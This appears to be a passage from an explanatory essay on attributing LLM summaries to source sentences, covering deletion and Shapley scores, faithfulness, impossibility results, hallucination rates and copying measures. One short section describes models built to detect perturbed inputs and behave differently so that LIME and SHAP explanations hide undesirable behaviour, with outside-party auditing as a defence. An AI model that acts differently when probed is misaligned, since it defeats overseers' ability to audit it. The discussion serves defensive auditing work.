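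Comparing texts cannot provide such evidence. The target summary shares the words "until spring" with s5, so a similarity search would rank s5 highly, even though deleting s5 changes nothing. ESCI, the trained surrogate, has the same weakness. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* defends the surrogate approach by warning that methods which observe only the edits to one input can create illusions of understanding. But someone who asks about one summary of one article wants to know what happens with that article, and editing the article shows this directly.

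The scores are enough for many purposes. A press officer, for example, can use them to check whether the summary would still mention the cracks without s2. Concluding that the model reasoned from s2 is harder to justify. That conclusion looks safe for the cracks, which no other sentence mentions, but it fails for the closure.

### Two models with the same scores

Two summarisers could treat s1, s2 and s4 identically but differ in how they use s3 and s5. Model A uses s3 and s5 together, and reports the closure if either mentions it. Model B uses s3, or s5 if s3 is missing.

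| Sentences kept | Model A uses | Model B uses | Closure in the summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| s3 and s5 | s3 and s5 | s3 | Yes, for both models |
| s3 only | s3 | s3 | Yes, for both models |
| s5 only | s5 | s5 | Yes, for both models |
| Neither | Nothing | Nothing | No, for both models |

Let a be 1 if a copy of the article keeps s3 and 0 otherwise, and define b the same way for s5. Model A reports the closure when 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b) equals 1, and Model B reports it when a + (1 − a)b equals 1. Both expressions expand to a + b − ab, so the two models produce the same summary for all 32 copies of the article.

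Every deletion-based estimator, including leave-one-out, Shapley values and interaction searches, calculates its scores from these outputs, so the same edits must give both models the same scores. A larger query budget would not distinguish them. Yet on the full article, s5 contributed to Model A's summary but not to Model B's, so a Shapley value of 0.15 for s5 wrongly suggests that Model B used it. A leave-one-out score of zero for s3 suggests that the models ignored that sentence, when both used it.

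Access to log probabilities might distinguish the models, for example if Model A gave "shut" a higher probability when both sentences were present. But the probabilities may also match, and then the Log Prob scores will too.

The investigator might learn more by changing "spring" to "summer" in s5 and leaving s3 alone. Model B would still write "spring", because it never gets as far as s5. If the new summary mentions summer, the summariser does not work like Model B. If the summary stays the same, the summariser may work like Model B, or it may use both sentences and prefer the earlier one when they conflict. More edits can rule out more accounts of how the summariser works, but several will always fit the results so far.

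If the council extended the closure and the newspaper corrected only s5, Model A's summary might reflect the correction, but Model B's would not. The deletion scores are the same for both models, so they can't be used to predict this difference.

### Faithfulness to behaviour and to reasoning

The faithfulness tests in the previous section checked whether scores match a model's behaviour. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, set a higher standard, defining faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning process. They distinguish this from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people, and consider it dangerous to confuse the two. For example, a judge shown a prediction that a defendant will reoffend may rely on an explanation that is convincing but wrong about how the model made the prediction.

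"Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems" argues that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. In that paper's terms, the MExGen user study measured plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people.

An explanation can help users make better decisions without showing how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would trust the more sensible-looking explanations and make better decisions, but they would learn nothing from the highlights about how the model reached its answer.

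Jacovi and Goldberg also identify three assumptions behind existing tests, without endorsing any of them. One is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning. The Mill Bridge pair contradicts this, at least for deletions, because the two models make the same predictions on every copy but work differently. Under this assumption, a method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for models that make the same decisions, so a method that correctly reported that Model A used s5 and Model B did not would count as unfaithful.

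Another assumption is that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. The last assumption, which directly concerns highlighted text, is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each contributes independently. Tests that delete the top-ranked text rely on this assumption, but it does not hold when the input repeats a fact, as it does with the closure.

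They respond to the long list of failed methods by arguing that strict faithfulness is the wrong target. An explanation is an approximation, so a determined critic can always find an input where it goes wrong. They would rather measure how faithful a method is for particular models, tasks or kinds of input. For summaries, this could mean trusting sentence scores on articles where each fact appears once, but not on repetitive ones.

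That is a good reply to complaints about accuracy, but it does not solve the problem of Models A and B. Measuring accuracy more finely would not help, because their scores can be perfectly accurate about behaviour and give no information about which process produced it.

### Influence without content

A sentence can change a summary by setting the summary's topic. Suppose the Mill Bridge article opened with "The council's transport committee met on Monday." Deleting that sentence might shift the summary from the closure to the repairs, even though neither summary mentions the committee. Replacing the sentence with a neutral one, as in the earlier check for s1, also works here if the replacement keeps the topic.

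A sentence's position also affects how much a model uses it. In *Lost-in-the-Later*, Tao, Hiatt and colleagues (2025) gave six language models up to 50 short factual sentences from Wikipedia and asked open-ended questions about the topic. They checked which quarter of the text supported each statement in the answers. The models used the first quarter most and the last quarter least. Shuffling the sentences for 450 questions shifted this pattern by only about 5%, so it was not simply a result of Wikipedia putting important facts first.

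A late sentence may score low because of its position. To test this, the investigator could move s5 to the top of the article and score it again. If the score rises, the original score partly reflected position, and it would be a mistake to call the sentence's content unimportant.

### Influence without support

A sentence can influence a claim without supporting it, as the invented misreading about 1931 showed. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) gives a real example. A BBC article reported that Zac Goldsmith had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London. It named Labour's Sadiq Khan as his likely rival and Boris Johnson as the current mayor. One system's summary began "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan". Removing every mention of Khan would very likely change that summary, so the sentences that mention him would score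 highly as a group, even though none of them supports the claim that he had been mayor.

Maynez and colleagues had three annotators check summaries of 500 XSUM articles for hallucinations, meaning content that the article does not support. Between 17% and 20% of each system's summaries misrepresented something in the article, compared with 7.4% of the summaries written by journalists. These systems are now old, but their mistakes show why a high influence score does not mean that a sentence supports the summary, since a summary can draw on a sentence and still misrepresent it.

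Testing whether a claim is supported requires comparing it with the source article, because similarity to another summary is a poor substitute. In the same study, an entailment model's scores had a correlation of 0.43 with the annotators' judgements of support. The correlation was 0.19 for BERTScore, which compared each summary with the journalist's version.

Automatic checks for hallucinations still make many mistakes on difficult cases. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) collected 660 summaries from ten language models, choosing passages on which popular detectors often disagreed. The best detector had a balanced accuracy of 58%, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure would be higher on ordinary summaries, because the selection left out the easy cases. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) reports that both trained detectors and language models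 used as judges still have difficulty identifying hallucinations.

People also miss things. Most of the FaithBench annotators were experts in hallucination detection, yet their first-round agreement was sometimes no better than chance, though it rose considerably after they discussed their disagreements. For an important claim, the investigator should use an entailment model to find candidate sentences, then have two people read them independently and discuss any disagreements.

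### Content that is not in the article

Summarisers can also add information from their training. In the study by Maynez and colleagues, 63% to 72% of the systems' summaries contained something that annotators could not find in the article or infer from it. One system outside the main annotation study correctly dated the London election to 2016, a year the article did not mention. But even for the best system, over 90% of the unsupported additions were wrong.

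XSUM's reference summaries are the opening sentences of BBC articles, separated from the text below them, and 73% of them contain information missing from that text. A model that imitates these summaries learns to add details that are not in the source. The DistilBART model in the MExGen tests was trained on XSUM, so some of its summaries probably included claims that did not come from any source sentence.

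Newer models still add unsupported content, even when told to use only the passage they are summarising and not their internal knowledge. Vectara, which sells hallucination detection, gave that instruction to models available in late 2025 and tested them on more than 7,700 articles. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite had the lowest rate, with hallucinations in 3.3% of its summaries. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Grok-4 were all above 10%, and Gemini 3 Pro was at 13.6%. Vectara's own detector produced these figures. They include misread passages as well as outside knowledge, so they do not measure how much of the unsupported content came from training.

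Some of the information that summarisers add to a passage is welcome. In FaithBench, annotators used the label "benign" for content that the passage did not support but that common knowledge or sound reasoning did. This was the most serious label for 21% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's summaries. Such a claim is true, but a search for its source in the passage would find nothing.

Open-ended requests leave more room for outside knowledge. Tao and colleagues asked models to use the supplied information to "tell me about" a topic. Once the text was long enough, 70% to 75% of the statements in most models' English answers followed from it. For the reasoning models o3 and Qwen 3 235B, the share reached only about 55%. Statements that did not follow from the text were most common near the end of an answer. Tao and colleagues point out that these statements may be memorised facts, generalisations or new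 inferences, so their measure does not show where a statement came from.

If a claim comes entirely from training, every sentence may score near zero for it. But a sentence can also score high for a fact it does not contain, if it prompts the summariser to add that fact. Suppose the Mill Bridge summary says that the bridge crosses the River Wend, which the article never mentions. Deleting s1 removes the name "Mill Bridge". If the summariser then leaves out the river, s1 gets a high score for that claim.

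A sentence may also score low because the article repeats its claim elsewhere, so the investigator should delete every mention of the claim at once. If the claim still appears in the summary, the summariser can supply it from training or infer it from the rest of the article.

Asking the model the question without the article can show that it can supply the fact from training, but not that it did so while summarising. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites a 2024 study that tested six models on questions they could answer. When an unrelated passage came before the question, the models stopped giving the answer in over 60% of cases.

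Changing the fact everywhere in the article is more informative. If s3 and s5 are both changed to say "autumn" and the summary also says "autumn", the model is taking the date from the text. If the summary keeps the old date, trained knowledge is a likely source. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* reports an earlier finding that when fluent passages contradicted models' trained knowledge, the models followed the passages 96% of the time, but the rate may be lower in other settings. When Tao and colleagues swapped the names of people and places in the text, the share of Gemini 1.5 Pro's statements that followed from the text fell from 76% to 65%.

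### What the impossibility results rule out

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that scores from complete and linear methods, such as SHAP, can be useless for predicting a model's response to a new input. A method is complete if its scores, like Shapley values, add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline, which here is the model's average output over a set of comparison inputs. A method is linear if it treats each feature separately when the model's output is a sum of separate feature effects.

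If a model has only one feature, completeness requires that feature's score to equal the model's output minus the baseline average. Suppose two loan models use only income. Both give an applicant a 0.6 chance of approval and average 0.5 over all applicants, so income scores 0.1 in each. But around this applicant's income, the chance of approval may rise with income in one model and fall in the other, so the applicant cannot tell from the score whether earning more would help.

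The theorem covers any test that uses only the scores to decide between two ways a model might behave near an input. Sensitivity is the probability that the test detects the behaviour when it is present, and specificity is the probability that it correctly finds the behaviour absent. Both refer to the worst case over all the models considered. Then:

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Flipping a coin gives 0.5 for both and already reaches this limit.

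The proof needs two assumptions. First, the feature can take a range of values around its current one, and the baseline includes values outside the range that the question is about. Second, the class of models is flexible enough to combine any behaviour of interest near the input with straight-line segments elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size can do this.

The theorem concerns the worst case, so a trained model might be easier to explain. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore tested neural networks on five tabular datasets and three image collections. SHAP performed close to random guessing in almost every test. LIME, which the theorem does not cover, did much better than guessing on some tabular tasks but not on images.

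This result mostly does not apply to leave-one-out on sentences. Its scores are not complete, and each one directly measures the effect of deleting a sentence. Deletion also gives each sentence only two states, present and absent, whereas the proof uses continuous inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues say the proof would extend to discrete inputs with more than a few values, which would include a sentence that an investigator can rewrite in many ways. A score based on deletion is therefore weak evidence about what a rewrite would do.

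Shapley values can mislead even when a sentence has only two states. The table shows three possible rules for the 0.3 that the closure adds to the Mill Bridge value.

| Rule for s3 and s5 | Shapley value of each | Drop when s3 alone is deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Either one is enough | 0.15 | 0 |
| Each adds 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Both are necessary | 0.15 | 0.3 |

Two sentences can have the same Shapley value even if deleting one has no effect and deleting the other removes its whole contribution. Bilodeau and colleagues describe a medical study in which researchers concluded from near-zero Shapley values that certain eligibility criteria for clinical trials had no effect on the survival results. That inference is not valid in general, and an editor who cut sentences because their Shapley values were near zero would make the same mistake.

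Bilodeau and colleagues propose defining the question precisely and then querying the model directly. For a single deletion, this is leave-one-out. A broader question, such as whether any change to the date in s5 affects the summary, needs more queries. If one random change in ten would reveal an effect, 22 independent changes give a 90% chance of seeing it, because 1 − 0.9²² is about 0.90. The number of queries can rise quickly. In one example with ten features, Bilodeau and colleagues needed roughly 20,000 to detect a small effect more than 90% of the time without false alarms.

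*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that the problem is worse than Bilodeau and colleagues suggest, because single-feature scores can fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features. It also proves a positive result for methods that score groups. This supports treating s3 and s5 as one unit when the question is about the closure.

### Models that respond differently to edited inputs

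The discussion so far has assumed that the summariser was not built to mislead. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed that a developer can manipulate explanations from both methods. A model may detect that edited inputs are unusual and behave differently on them. The scores would then describe behaviour that ordinary users never encounter. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence against such attacks.

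Monteiro Paes and colleagues acknowledge that someone could steer explanations to hide undesirable behaviour. They propose that a party other than the developer should compute the explanations, choose the edited inputs and have a large query budget. Perturbation methods make this practical because the outside party only has to query the model. The researchers also recommend combining the scores with other types of explanation where possible.

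This arrangement prevents a developer from selecting only the edits that make the model look good. The model could still recognise edits, so the outside party also has to choose ones that are hard to recognise, such as deletions of single sentences. The outside party can also compare several kinds of edit. If a passage seems to have no influence when deleted but clearly matters in fluent rewrites, someone should find out why.

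### What access to the weights would add

If the weights are available, an investigator can also change the model's calculations part-way through, which could distinguish Model A from Model B. Suppose both models first collect information from the article and then write the summary. The investigator runs each model on the full article and erases whatever it collected from s3 before the writing starts. Model A's summary still includes the closure because the model also collected it from s5, while Model B's summary omits it because the model had already skipped s5.

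Real language models do not divide their work so neatly. They process every token of s5, so "passing over" it would mean that no information from s5 reached the words about the closure. To check this, the investigator would first have to find where the model carries that information.

Internal evidence could also help show whether a claim came from the article or from training. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* describes earlier work on copying heads, which are attention heads that carry material from the context into the output, and on feed-forward modules, which can overwrite that material with knowledge from training. If disabling the copying heads removed "spring" from the summary and disabling the relevant feed-forward modules did not, the date probably came from the article.

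An attention map alone would be much weaker evidence. Jacovi and Goldberg note that researchers once regarded attention as interpretable by design until later studies cast doubt on its faithfulness. They want methods considered interpretable by design to pass the same tests as any other explanation. Editing a model's internals also raises the out-of-distribution objection again, since disabling a component may put the network into a state it never enters in normal use. The evidence also applies only to the model whose internals the investigator examined.

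Monteiro Paes and colleagues caution that explanations like those from their method, MExGen, are local and do not fully characterise how a model generates its output. The table lists common findings with the claims they support, the claims they do not support, and the test that would help to check the unsupported claims.

| Finding | Supported claim | Unsupported claim | Extra test |
|---|---|---|---|
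| Deleting s2 lowers the value well beyond the noise floor | This summary depends on s2 under this edit, scalariser and decoding | The model reasoned from s2 | Change the model's internal calculations, if the weights are available |
| Deleting s1 lowers the value | The summary changes without s1 | The summary repeats the facts in s1 | Replace s1 with a neutral sentence that keeps the reference |
| s3 and s5 both score zero | Neither deletion alone changes the summary | The model ignored both sentences | Delete both together |
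| s5 has a Shapley value of 0.15 | s5 adds 0.15 on average over all orders | Deleting s5 from the full article will lower the value | Delete s5 alone |
| A late sentence scores low | Deleting it there has little effect | Its content would have little effect anywhere | Move it to the top and score it again |
| A sentence scores high for one claim | The claim depends on that sentence | The sentence supports the claim | Run an entailment check, then have people read the source |
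| Every sentence scores near zero for one claim | No single deletion removes the claim | The claim came from training | Delete every mention, then change the fact throughout the article |
| A developer's tests find that a sensitive passage has no influence | The passage had no effect in those tests | The passage has no effect in ordinary use | Have an outside party choose the edits and repeat the tests |

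## Telling paraphrase from abstraction

A paraphrase restates a source passage at the same level of detail, while an abstraction generalises a passage or combines it with others. The opening example in the MExGen paper seems to contain both. In a news story, police report "further skeletal remains" near a human skull that workers found by a slip road of the M54, an English motorway. The summary repeats the phrase about the remains but replaces "M54" with "motorway". Both source passages received high scores.

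Monteiro Paes and colleagues have changed the caption to this example. In March 2024, they wrote that the algorithm "captures" copied text and abstract concept mappings. In 2025, they wrote that the highest-scoring phrases "suggest" that the model closely paraphrases text and also abstracts concepts. The later wording is more careful, but both captions attribute a reader's judgement to the scores. "Further skeletal remains" is labelled copied text in one caption and a close paraphrase in the other, and the scores cannot be used to determine which label is right.

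### What the score contributes

IBM's *MExGen Quick Start* notebook runs C-LIME on the same story with DistilBART, scoring whole sentences and using the probability of the target summary as the scalariser. The summary begins "Police investigating the discovery of a human skull on a motorway in Shropshire" and goes on to report that they "have said further skeletal remains have been found". The sentence about the remains scored 0.629 and the sentence with "M54" scored 0.515. None of the other six sentences scored above 0.031.

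IBM takes the sentence's score of 0.515 as a sign that the model turned "M54 slip road" into "motorway". But the sentence also contains "a human skull", which the summary copies word for word, and "human" appears nowhere else in the story. The sentence would probably have scored high even if the summary had not mentioned a road.

Scoring phrases, as in the paper's figure, locates the influence more precisely but does not show what the model did with the phrase. Suppose one summariser writes "A skull lay by the M54" and another writes "A skull lay by a motorway". When the investigator deletes "M54" from the story, both write "A skull lay by a road". If the scalariser checks whether the original claim about the road survives, its value falls from 1 to 0 for both summarisers, so "M54" scores 1 for both. The investigator has to compare the summaries with the source to learn that one summariser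 copied the name and the other generalised it.

### Measuring shared wording

Researchers usually measure copying by counting the words a summary shares with its source. *Newsroom* (Grusky, Naaman and Artzi, 2018) defined two such measures to compare how news publications write summaries.

Their method starts at the first word of the summary and finds the longest run of words that also appears in the article. It marks this run as a fragment and continues from the next word. A word that appears nowhere in the article counts as new. The two measures are:

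Coverage = (1/m) × Σ |f|

Density = (1/m) × Σ |f|²

Here m is the number of words in the summary, |f| is the number of words in a fragment, and the sums run over all fragments. Coverage is the share of the summary's words that belong to a fragment. Density is the average length of the fragment that each word belongs to, with new words counting as zero. Grusky and colleagues give the example of a ten-word summary with fragments of three and four words. Its coverage is 7/10, or 0.7, and its density is (9 + 16)/10, or 2.5.

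DistilBART's summary of the skull story has 21 words. The table lists its fragments, ignoring capitals and punctuation.

| Shared fragments | Words | Sum of squared lengths |
|---|---|---|
| "said further skeletal remains" | 4 | 16 |
| "a human skull" | 3 | 9 |
| Eight single words, such as "police" and "found" | 8 | 8 |
| Total | 15 | 33 |

Coverage is 15/21, or 0.71, and density is 33/21, or 1.57. Most of the summary's words come from the story, but seldom several in a row.

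Another common measure is the share of new n-grams, which are runs of n words that do not appear in the source. In this summary, 6 of the 21 words are new (29%), as are 15 of the 20 two-word runs (75%) and 16 of the 19 three-word runs (84%). The same summary can look fairly extractive or highly abstractive depending on n, so a study should report the share for several values of n.

### What word counts miss

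The six new words in the summary are "investigating", "discovery", "motorway", "Shropshire" and "have", which occurs twice. "Investigating" is a variant of "investigation" in the story, and "discovery" restates that workers found the skull. "Have" comes from a change of tense. Only "motorway" generalises anything, but all six count equally towards the share of new words.

"Shropshire" adds a fact that is not stated in the text DistilBART received, although a reader could infer the county from the mention of Telford. Both "Shropshire" and "motorway" appear in the opening sentence of the original BBC article, *More human remains found near Telford motorway*. DistilBART learned to summarise by imitating such openings, which XSUM removes from the input, so it may well have learned to name the county and the type of road.

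Counting shared words can also fail to detect a false claim. "The workers were missing" uses only words from the skull story, so its coverage is 1, but the story does not contain that claim. Its density is only 1, because no two of its words appear together in the story. Grusky and colleagues introduced density partly because a writer can rearrange an article's words to express ideas that the article does not contain.

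High density does not rule out abstraction either, because a summary can combine facts while copying long phrases. "Mill Bridge has cracks in two of its supports" takes "Mill Bridge" from s1 and "cracks in two of its supports" from s2 in the Mill Bridge article, and adds only "has". Coverage is 8/9, or 0.89, and density is (4 + 36)/9, or 4.4, so the sentence looks almost entirely extractive. But a reader would need both source sentences to learn which bridge has the cracks.

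In *Abstractiveness Metrics for Evaluating Text Summarization*, Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala (2026) object that the share of new n-grams counts each n-gram as either entirely new or not new, and ignores the length of the source. They cube the share of summary words that do not match the source and multiply the result by the harmonic mean of the lengths of the source and summary. This separates mostly copied summaries more sharply, but it still depends on matching words, so "motorway" and "Shropshire" again count the same.

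They also flag a summary as a hallucination risk when it uses much more new wording than the human reference. By this rule, 22 of 50 CNN/Daily Mail summaries from Pegasus, a summarisation model fine-tuned on XSUM, were high-risk. An accurate summary with that much new wording would also be flagged, so the flag is only a reason to read the summary.

### How much recent models copy

Most recent studies of abstraction in summaries use these counts, so their results mainly concern wording. In the largest comparison here, *Not too long do read*, Lyu and Ke (2025) had five open-weight language models write very short summaries of 35,621 scientific abstracts and compared these summaries with ones that researchers had written for annotated bibliographies.

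| Writer | New words | New two-word runs | New three-word runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 46.1% | 86.3% | 95.1% |
| Llama 4 | 39.9% | 81.6% | 92.7% |
| gpt-oss | 39.2% | 80.9% | 92.7% |
| Qwen3 | 37.7% | 80.7% | 92.9% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.4% | 77.1% | 90.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 33.5% | 73.8% | 87.9% |

Lyu and Ke conclude that the models are more extractive than people, and all five clearly use fewer new words. But the researchers may have read the whole paper, while the models were given only its abstract. Some of the researchers' new words could come from other parts of the paper, just as "Shropshire" came from outside DistilBART's input.

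The models' settings may matter too. Lyu and Ke turned off the reasoning mode of DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss and Qwen3 to save time. *Reasoning or Not?* (2025) finds that, on two collections of dialogues, models with reasoning used more new words and had lower coverage than models without it. It interprets this as more abstraction, which may make the summaries less faithful to the dialogue.

Training data also affects how much a model copies. In the tests by Katwe and colleagues, Pegasus shared 68% of its words with XSUM articles, while a BART model trained on CNN/Daily Mail shared 97%. *SCURank* (2026) reports that small models had lower coverage and density after training on summaries from several large language models, though they still copied more than those models or human writers. It suggests that this training encourages a model to capture meaning instead of copying text, but lower coverage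 and density are evidence only of less copying.

More copying is sometimes desirable, so someone who wants accurate summaries should not treat a high share of new words as a goal. *BLooP* (2026) describes a way to push a language model towards two-word sequences from the source as it writes. With this method, Llama produced fewer new n-grams on CNN/Daily Mail, and its summaries were more factually consistent in human and automatic evaluations. The new n-grams that remained were also slightly more likely to appear in the reference summaries.

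### Predictions with and without the article

In an older line of work, researchers test whether each word in a summary depends on the article at all. Xu and Durrett (2021), in *Dissecting Generation Modes for Abstractive Summarization Models via Ablation and Attribution*, studied BART models, which were among the best summarisers at the time. At each step, they gave several versions of BART the summary written so far and compared their probabilities for the next token.

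One version was the summariser with the full article. Another was the same summariser without the article. A third was the original language model, which had no training in summarisation and also saw no article. To compare two sets of probabilities, they added up the absolute differences:

D(P, Q) = Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

The sum runs over every token in the vocabulary, and the distance ranges from 0 to 2. Suppose the summariser gives "motorway" a probability of 0.8 and "road" 0.2 with the article, but 0.1 and 0.9 without it. The distance is 0.7 + 0.7, or 1.4, so the article strongly affects the prediction.

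Xu and Durrett sorted tokens into four modes by how far each version without the article was from the full summariser. They counted distances up to 0.5 as close. The two mixed modes required one close distance and one of at least 1.5. The table gives each mode's share of tokens for XSUM.

| Mode | Language model, no article | Summariser, no article | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model-like | Close | Close | 17.6% |
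| Dependent on the article | Far | Far | 69.6% |
| Learned in fine-tuning | Far | Close | 2.1% |
| Learned in pre-training | Close | Far | 2.5% |

About 8% of tokens fell between these regions. The language-model-like tokens included many function words and predictable names, such as "Nations" after "United". Some of the fine-tuning cases came from a stock phrase, "in our series of letters from African journalists", which opens 0.5% of XSUM's summaries. The pre-training cases were more common on CNN/Daily Mail and may partly reflect memorised articles. Xu and Durrett found matches for 4.46% of the dataset's test examples in OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages.

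A name copied from the article depends on the article as much as a generalisation does, so the figure of 69.6% does not measure the share of abstraction. The results are more useful for words that are missing from the source, because they show that such a word may come from a predictable phrase or a pattern in the training data rather than from generalisation.

For tokens that depended on the article, Xu and Durrett also gave the summariser one sentence at a time. With the best single sentence as input, the median probability of the chosen token was 0.96 on XSUM and 1.0 on CNN/Daily Mail, so one sentence was usually enough.

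They then looked for tokens that no single sentence made likely but a pair of sentences did. A pair raised the probability by at least 0.5 in 16.7% of the cases they examined on CNN/Daily Mail and 6.0% on XSUM. In one sports story, the model wrote "UCI", the initials of cycling's governing body, although they did not appear in the article. The best single sentence gave the token a probability of 0.16, but two sentences together gave it 0.71.

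Xu and Durrett report that most of these cases occurred at the start of a summary, before its topic was set. A pair of sentences may make a topic more likely without the model combining their facts, so these cases may be weaker evidence of combination than they appear.

Their examples also show why deleting part of an article should be paired with showing the model that part alone. For a summary that began with "David", showing the model only the word "minister" from the article raised the probability of "Cameron" from 0.01 to 0.90. Hiding "minister" in the full article left the probability at 0.99, because the rest of the article was enough to predict the name. A deletion score for "minister" would therefore be zero, although that word alone could lead the model to the name.

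These numbers come from a 2021 study of models already in use by 2020. The full method also needs the probability of every possible next token, which few hosted models provide. An investigator with access to log-probabilities could at least compare the probability of "motorway" after the same opening words with and without the article. A newer chat model may ask for the missing article, so the investigator should first check that the comparison makes sense. As with Models A and B on the Mill Bridge article, a match between two versions would not prove that they work in the same way, a risk that Xu and Durrett acknowledge.

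### A replacement test

The following procedure is a proposal, not an established test. It combines influence scores with a comparison of wording, then edits the source phrase to change its meaning. An abstraction should stay the same if the new detail belongs to the same category, and change if it doesn't. For example, if the source mentions the M54 and the summary says "motorway", the summary should still say "motorway" when the M54 is replaced with the M6, another motorway, but not when it is replaced with the A442, an ordinary main road. A copy or paraphrase that names the road should change in both cases.

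1. Score the single phrase "M54" for the single claim that the skull was on a motorway, so that effects on the rest of the summary do not enter the score.
2. Measure the overlap between the summary's phrase and the influential source phrase. "Further skeletal remains" has a coverage of 1 and a density of 3, while "motorway" has zero for both. Where overlap is low, check whether each phrase implies the other. If both directions hold, the summary paraphrases. If only the source implies the summary, it generalises.
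3. Replace "M54" with "M6" in one copy of the story and with "A442" in another, and see which word the summariser uses for the road.
4. Remove every detail that suggests a motorway and see whether the word survives. In this story, that means removing "M54", both mentions of a slip road and the reference to junction four.

A person should check the second step, because an entailment model may not infer that the M54 is a motorway. In the published example, the summary generalises the road but also changes where workers found the skull, from alongside a slip road to "on a motorway".

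A similar replacement can test for copying. If the investigator changes "further skeletal remains" to "more human bones" in the source and the summary changes to match, the summariser is following the source's wording. If the summary still has "skeletal remains", the summariser probably supplies that wording itself.

The summariser should process each version several times, because "motorway" may appear in some summaries and not in others by chance. Five calls per version are enough to detect a clean split, in which the word appears in every summary of the original and in none of the A442 version. The four versions therefore need 20 calls, not counting the scoring.

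| Word in the target summary | Results of the edits | What they indicate | What remains ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| "motorway" | Stays with M6; disappears with A442 and after full removal | Abstraction, because the word follows the type of road | Whether the model knows this road or just links "M" and a number with "motorway" |
| "M54" | Becomes "M6" and then "A442" | Copying or paraphrase, because the summary keeps the detail | Whether the surrounding wording also comes from the source |
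| "motorway" | Stays with A442; disappears after full removal | Other details, such as "slip road", are enough | Which detail matters, and whether "M54" contributes |
| "motorway" | Disappears with A442, but stays when "M54" alone is deleted | The model responds to the road's name, but other details can replace it | Whether "A442" removed the evidence for a motorway or added evidence against it |
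| "motorway" | Stays after every edit | The word does not depend on the road details | Whether it comes from training, a stock phrase or the rest of the story |
| "motorway" | Disappears even with M6 | The summary reacts to something other than the type of road, or varies by chance | Any label, until more calls and other edits give a consistent result |

A word that stays in the summary after every edit to the source is especially hard to interpret when the story has been published. HuffPost UK's *More Remains Found After Skull Discovered By M54 Slip Road* (2015) opens with the same eight words as DistilBART's summary and also mentions a motorway. That report could have been in the model's pre-training data, but police stories often begin this way, so the match does not prove that the model memorised anything. Repeating the test on an invented story with the same structure would rule out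 memory of the event, but not a general tendency to produce "motorway" in such stories.

Testing whether a summary claim combines facts from different sentences requires replacing each fact separately. For "Mill Bridge has cracks in two of its supports", the investigator could change the name in s1 to "Elm Bridge" and, in another copy, change "cracks" in s2 to "rust". If the first edit changes only the name in the summary and the second changes only the damage, the claim draws on both sentences. Deleting either sentence might remove the whole claim without showing what each sentence contributed.

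The test needs to be tried on summaries whose type is already known. An investigator could instruct one summariser to give every road's exact name and another to mention only the kind of road, then run the test on both without knowing which is which. If the test often mislabels them, it will not be reliable for a model without such instructions.
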